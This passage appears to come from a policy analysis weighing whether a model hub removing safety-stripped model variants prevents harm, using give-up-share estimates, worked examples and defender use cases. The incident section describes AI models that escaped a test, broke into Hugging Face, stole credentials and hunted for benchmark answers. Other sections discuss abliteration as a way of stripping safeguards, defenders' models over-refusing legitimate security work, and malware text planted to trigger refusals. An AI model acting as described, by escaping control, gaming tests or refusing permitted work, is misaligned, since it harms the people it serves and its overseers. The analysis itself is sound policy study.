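The piracy results suggest that people give up when they run out of sources they already know. Suppose ten sites host the same stripped models, and each user happens to know three of those sites. The table shows how the share of users who know no working site grows as more sites remove the models.

| Sites that have removed the models | Users who know no remaining site |
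|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 1% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 7 | 29% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 9 | 70% |

After the first removal, every user still knows at least two other sites, so nobody has to search. The ninth removal leaves another 23% of users without a familiar site, although the ninth site is no bigger or better known than the first. These users can still search for the tenth site or ask on a forum, but some will give up rather than make that effort.

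This would explain why blocking The Pirate Bay in 2012 failed and later blocks had some effect, even though it was the most popular piracy site. It would also explain why closing 49 booter addresses in 2022 worked no better than closing 15 in 2018. The number of closures matters less than which sites remain, and two of the largest booters remained in 2022.

The result changes if users know fewer sites. If each user knew only one of the ten, and users were split evenly among them, every removal, including the first, would leave a tenth of users without a source. If most people who use stripped models know only Hugging Face, removing every copy from that site could have the same effect as removing them from many sites. Nobody has surveyed these users about which other sources they know.

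### What carries over to stripped models

Extra effort is most likely to deter people who act on impulse. Someone in a crisis may no longer want to take an overdose by the time they could reach a second shop, and a teenager who can't find a booter tonight may have forgotten the quarrel by tomorrow. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026), an Australian study, supports pack limits as a way to reduce the doses people take on impulse, but describes their effect on repeated poisonings as doubtful. By the same reasoning, removing a stripped model should deter people who are only curious far more than a fraudster who plans to run scams for months.

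The isolated user Hunter worried about may be only curious at first, so a failed download might keep him away from the model. Of the three fields, paracetamol is the closest comparison to his case, but it is also the one where researchers are least sure the obstacle worked.

Booter customers need a working service every time they want an attack, so a closure interrupts all of them at once. A downloaded model keeps working, so restricting GPT-4chan didn't affect the thousand or more downloads that people had already made. Removal can only affect people who don't yet have a copy, and each of them has to find one only once. Someone who looks once a month, with a 20% chance of finding a working copy each time, has a 93% chance of finding one within a year. If he stops after two attempts, his chance is 36%. In this example, the share of people who give up without a copy is either 7% or 64%, depending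 entirely on how long they keep looking.

But downloaded models become outdated. Someone with a stripped model from 2024 may want a better one in 2026 and would then need to find a source again. A hub that kept stripped variants off its site for years would therefore also inconvenience some people who already had one, just as piracy blocks affect people who want this year's films.

Film pirates also had a good legal alternative in streaming services, which offered many of the same films with less trouble for a few pounds a month. For someone who loses access to a stripped model, the nearest equivalent is an official release, which is just as easy to get but may refuse the requests he wanted the stripped model for. He has more reason than a film pirate to keep looking, so q may be lower for him than for the people Danaher and colleagues studied. But someone who only wanted fewer lectures from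 a chatbot might settle for a permissive official release.

Replacing a stripped model should be at least as easy as reviving a booter. A booter's operator needs servers, a payment system and a new address, and risks arrest, yet half of those who came back in 2022 did so within a day. Restoring a stripped model only requires uploading a file to another site. But the revived booters lost most of their visitors, so a replacement model may reach few of the original's users even if it appears quickly. A police closure probably also discourages more people than a hub's removal of a model would, because the police notice warns visitors that they could be breaking the law, while a missing model page gives no such warning.

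## How large is the effect of one hub's decision?

Nobody has measured the give-up share for stripped models, so any estimate of the effect of Hugging Face's decision rests partly on guesses. Putting guesses into the formula for harm prevented, n × q × h × (1 − r) summed over groups, at least shows which of them matter. All inputs in the example below are illustrative.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100,000 people look for a stripped variant and 100 of them mean to do harm. Of those 100, 60 are determined and 40 are casual. With a stripped variant, each determined person would do 10 units of harm and each casual person would do 1. If Hugging Face removes every stripped variant, 2% of the determined people and 30% of the casual people give up. In both groups r is 0.5, so people who give up can still do half the harm with a substitute such as an official release.

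With the variants up, the determined people do 600 units of harm and the casual ones do 40, which makes 640. After the removal, an average of 1.2 determined people and 12 casual people have no variant. The harm prevented is:

(60 × 0.02 × 10 × 0.5) + (40 × 0.30 × 1 × 0.5) = 6 + 6 = 12 units

Removal therefore leaves 13.2 of the 100 ill-intentioned people without a variant but prevents only about 1.9% of the harm, because most of those who give up would have done little damage with a variant and can still do half of that damage without one.

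A small percentage reduction can still be worthwhile. If the 640 units represented £64 million of fraud, removal would save the victims £1.2 million.

### Which guess matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Harm prevented (units) | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 640 | 1.9% |
| No determined people give up | 6 of 640 | 0.9% |
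| 10% of determined people give up | 36 of 640 | 5.6% |
| 20% of determined people give up | 66 of 640 | 10.3% |
| No casual people give up | 6 of 640 | 0.9% |
| All casual people give up | 26 of 640 | 4.1% |
| Substitutes preserve 10% of the harm | 21.6 of 640 | 3.4% |
| Substitutes preserve 90% of the harm | 2.4 of 640 | 0.4% |
| Each determined person does 100 units | 66 of 6,040 | 1.1% |
| 20 people are determined and 80 casual | 14 of 280 | 5.0% |

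How much harm removal prevents depends most on how many determined people give up. Each additional percentage point of determined people who give up prevents 3 units of harm, compared with 0.2 for casual people. Removal would prevent more harm if a tenth of the determined people gave up than if every casual person did.

There is little evidence about the give-up share. A share of 2% assumes that nearly everyone with a serious plan finds another copy or makes one, much as booter customers seem to have found other booters. But a determined person isn't necessarily skilled. A committed fraudster who knows nothing about computers might give up if the model's page is gone, or he might ask on a forum and have a copy by the evening.

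Depending on r, removal would prevent between 0 units, if substitutes were perfect, and 24, if they were useless. The value of r probably also differs between determined and casual people. *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that attackers mostly don't need stripped models because they can pick an official release that refuses little. Cisco sells security products, but CAISI's exploit tests on GLM-5.2 support the point for hacking. If r were 0.8 for determined people and 0.2 for casual ones, removal would still prevent 12 units, but 9.6 of them would come from the casual group.

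If determined people are assumed to be more dangerous, the hub's decision prevents more harm but a smaller percentage of the total, because total harm grows faster than the harm prevented. A hub that worries about rare, very damaging attacks should therefore consider the amount of harm prevented as well as the percentage.

### If every large hub acted

Suppose all the large hubs removed stripped variants, and the share who give up rose to 10% for determined people and 60% for casual ones. The value of r stays at 0.5 because the substitutes are still there. Thirty of the 100 ill-intentioned people would have no variant, and removal would prevent 42 units of harm, or 6.6%, which is three and a half times the effect of Hugging Face acting alone. If only 4% of the determined people gave up, removal would prevent 24 units, or 3.8%.

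A hub that acts alone can also prevent less harm than the example assumes. Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai's users organised on the chat service Discord, saved the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the ban before carrying it out, so users had time to prepare. If a removal by Hugging Face set off a similar effort and halved both give-up shares, the removal would prevent 6 units of harm instead of 12.

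### What harmless users would lose

A fair estimate has to apply the same assumptions to the other 99,900 people in the example, who mean no harm. If stripping is so easy that removing stripped models from the hub stops no attacker, removal also barely hinders skilled researchers and defenders, who can strip models themselves. If removal deters novices, it also deters the harmless ones, who far outnumber the harmful ones.

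If a tenth of the harmless people are skilled and give up as rarely as the determined group (2%), while the rest give up as often as the casual group (30%), removal would leave about 200 skilled people and 27,000 others without a variant. That is roughly 2,000 harmless people for every ill-intentioned one.

When a hub doesn't host a stripped model, skilled people who follow rules may give up on getting one more often than equally skilled criminals. A bank may forbid its security team to download a model from an unknown file-sharing site or to alter one itself, a restriction criminals don't face.

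**Red-teaming**, like penetration testing, means attacking a system with its owner's permission, and a model that refuses to write attacks is of limited use for it. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools among the applications it found, and many such tools could serve an authorised tester as well as a criminal. Hadetskyi and colleagues wanted a model for authorised hacking tests and stripped 24 models themselves, so a hub's decision to remove stripped models would have affected them little.

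Stripped models also serve as **research controls**. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether safety training reduces helpfulness more in some languages than in others. A poor answer in Thai could result from safety training or from weak Thai. To separate the two, they compared four official releases with ready-made stripped copies of the same models from Hugging Face. Each pair answered questions that sound dangerous but aren't, in English and five other languages, and another model judged which answer was more helpful.

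With Google's Gemma 3, the stripped copy's success rate was on average 19 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English. The gap was 11 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and almost zero for Meta's Llama 3.3, while Qwen3's rate was 10 points higher in English. So the penalty for speakers of other languages was large in two of the four models, although the paper's summary describes it as general.

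Yoon and colleagues explain that base models would have been unsuitable controls because they often can't hold a coherent conversation. Developers train "helpful-only" versions without safety data but keep them private. Stripped variants were therefore the best controls available. The researchers probably didn't need hosted copies, since they had four data-centre GPUs and abliteration needs no retraining. As a check, they also trained two smaller models that differed only in whether a quarter of the training examples concerned safety.

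Removal might do more harm to later researchers who want to repeat the study. The same maker produced all four stripped copies, so losing one account could remove the exact files the study used. Another team could make new copies, but if its results differed, it wouldn't know whether the languages or the stripping caused the difference.

**Defensive security** has the best evidence on the harm refusals do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending computer systems in a US competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Across the three models, refusals were most common for requests to secure a system against attack (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%). The models refused students who said they had permission more often (21.8%) than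 students who didn't say so (11.6%).

These models are from 2024, so their refusal rates are outdated, but the rates suggest a way to estimate what a stripped copy adds for a defender. If an official open-weight release refuses 6.6% of legitimate requests, it already answers about 93% of them. The refused requests may be the most urgent, though, and Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent may be unable to rephrase a request as a person would.

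The same 93% allows a rough comparison of benefits and harms. If the 27,200 harmless people who give up each lose 6.6% of what a stripped variant would have given them, their combined loss equals the full benefit to about 1,800 people. Removal prevents 12 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if one unit outweighs the benefit to about 150 harmless users. If substitutes preserve only half the benefit, that threshold rises to about 1,100 users. The harm to someone who loses his savings to a scam may well outweigh the benefit to 150 people who wanted a less restrictive chatbot, but the comparison is much harder if some of those 150 are defending hospitals.

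### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders of unrestricted models often cite an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

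Hugging Face used AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agent had done. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, rather than the days it says such work usually takes. Running the model itself also meant that no stolen credentials left its systems.

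But GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's official release, not a stripped variant. If Hugging Face had removed every stripped variant the month before, its investigators could have done the same work. The case is good evidence for the value of open-weight models but almost none for the value of hosting stripped ones. Hugging Face itself says the case is not an argument against safety measures on the commercial models.

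Later accounts have blurred this distinction. Cisco Talos calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", although CAISI had found that it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. According to Soni and Singh, Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". The model his company used did have restrictions, but they didn't interfere with the company's work.

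The attacker didn't need a hub's stripped models either. The agent ran on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, and according to Cisco Talos, OpenAI had removed their safeguards for that test. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that Z.ai had also used to test GLM-5.3.

Other defenders have run into the same obstacle. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a team that asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to check its own software for security flaws. One agent stopped early and the other proposed switching to a less capable model, so the team went elsewhere. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, an article by the technology consultancy WWT, adds that some attackers now put text in their malware to make defenders' models refuse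 to study it.

Defenders have several alternatives to a stripped variant. WWT recommends applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduce refusals for authorised work. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) urges security teams to set up an open-weight model before they need one. This suits large organisations better than small ones, because a model like GLM-5.2 needs data-centre hardware.

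Cisco Talos also suggests keeping a smaller unconstrained model as a fallback and automatically sending it whatever the main model refuses. A stripped variant would suit that role, but a small security team without the skill to make one would lose that option if hubs stopped offering them.

### Losing sight of the variants

What researchers know about stripped models comes largely from the makers publishing them on a public site. Lin and colleagues identified most of the uncensored models in their study by following public links between models and datasets, starting from a small set whose status they knew. 10a Labs used upload dates to track how quickly makers adopted Weidmann's automated tool. It found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new originals. If the makers had used private file-sharing groups, outsiders might have taken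 much longer to notice the tool's spread.

10a Labs acknowledges that it didn't cover private repositories or other sites such as ModelScope, a Chinese hub. If stripped variants left Hugging Face, more of them would end up in places like these. The number of visible models would fall sharply, and a hub could mistake that for a drop in use.

This loss doesn't appear in the formula, but it would make every term in it harder to estimate. The loss would be limited, because a model's page has little information about what people do with the model. 10a Labs found the descriptions of applications on GitHub more informative, and those would stay public. Hugging Face could also keep a record of each model it removed, with its description, date and links to other models but without the weights, and give researchers access to it. At present, all this information can be lost when an account is deleted.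 10a Labs could count the 936 copies from one such account only because it had collected its data before the account vanished.

### Options short of removal

A hub can also leave the files up and withdraw some of the services that make them easy to find and use.

| Option | What it mainly changes | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding variants from search | q for people who don't already know a model's name | Direct links and one-step loading |
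| Requiring a login or acceptance of terms | q slightly, and how well the hub can estimate n | The same files, for anyone who registers |
| Refusing compressed formats | q for people with ordinary computers | Full-size files |
| Removing only models marketed for attacks | q hardly at all | Near-identical models with milder descriptions |

**Hiding variants from search** would mostly affect newcomers. Someone with a link from a forum wouldn't notice, and a program that loads a model by name would still work. A hub might not need to hide many variants, because most models attract little notice even when they are listed. Wu and colleagues considered about 967,000 larger models that were at least six months old, and only 7% had at least two likes. But if a hub hid only the popular variants, visitors would see the next ones on the list. Hiding models would also make them harder for outside researchers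 to count.

**A login or a set of conditions** adds a small obstacle. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found 85 Hugging Face discussions about permission to use a model, most of them requests for access. This shows that restrictions annoy people, but not how many leave because of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that restricted models, including Meta's Llama series, made up more than 3.6% of downloads, so many people do complete the process when they want a model enough.

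A criminal can register under a false name and click "accept". One of the stripped versions of GLM-5.3 that Stokel-Walker found in November 2026 already had these requirements. Registration would still help a hub to count the people who want these models and to close the accounts of those it catches misusing them. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that the number of people with access affects how well a provider can respond to violations. But closing an account doesn't disable a model the user has already downloaded, so h would change little. The restriction would also have to cover every repackaged copy, or users would take an unrestricted one.

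**Refusing compressed formats** would affect people with laptops more than people with data-centre hardware. Demand for convenient formats is high. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. A research group like Yoon's could keep using full-size files, while a beginner would need to convert a model or find a converted copy on another site. Small models are fairly easy to convert, though, and 41% of the stripped models and copies 10a Labs identified had between 3 and 8 billion weights.

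None of these options would change r much, and those that affect only casual users can't prevent much harm. In the worked example, if every casual person gave up and no determined person did, the hub would prevent 20 of the 640 units of harm, or 3.1%. The hub also can't distinguish the 40 casual people who mean harm from the 90,000 or so who don't. Unlike removal, refusing compressed formats would at least spare most researchers.

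### How a hub could measure the give-up share

Hugging Face could replace some of these guesses with measurements, because it has records that outsiders lack. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom worked at the company, used its internal logs to count at most one download per user per day, which can't be done with the public figures. The company could also record what people searched for before they downloaded a model, and what they did after requesting a file that was no longer there.

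The easiest experiment would be for a hub to hide stripped variants from the search results of randomly chosen accounts and see how many of those users still downloaded one. This would not require removing any models, and the hub could test a login requirement in the same way.

The hub could measure the effect of removal by staggering it across countries. It would first withdraw all stripped variants in a few randomly chosen countries, then add more countries every few months until it had withdrawn the variants everywhere. Countries where the variants were still available would serve as the comparison group. Withdrawing one model at a time in every country would be less useful, because people would switch to a similar model on the same site.

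The hub shouldn't announce the removal dates in advance, since advance notice gave Civitai's users time to save everything. The study should focus on people who don't yet have a copy and follow them for at least six months. The fall in attacks after the 2022 booter closures lasted only about six weeks, so a short study could mistake a delay for a lasting effect.

Hugging Face can't tell from its own logs who went elsewhere. To measure this, other hubs would have to share their download counts by country. A rise in downloads of the stripping tools would suggest that people were making their own variants. Suppose 1,000 people in a country would normally look for their first stripped variant in a given month. If 600 of them went to other hubs and 130 stripped a model themselves, fewer than 270 gave up, because some of the rest would have used a VPN or got a copy from a friend, and one person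 who finds a copy may supply many others.

An average give-up share of 27% would match the worked example, but it would mostly reflect harmless, casual users. Applying it to the harm, with r at 0.5, would overstate the share of harm that removal prevents as 13.6%, about seven times the correct figure of 1.9%.

The hub can't identify the 60 determined people, but it could look separately at users who resemble them, such as those who had downloaded models marketed for hacking before the removal and were looking for newer ones. If only 2% of these users gave up, that would support the low estimate. If 20% did, and the people who would do most of the harm behaved the same way, removal by one hub would prevent about 10% of the harm.
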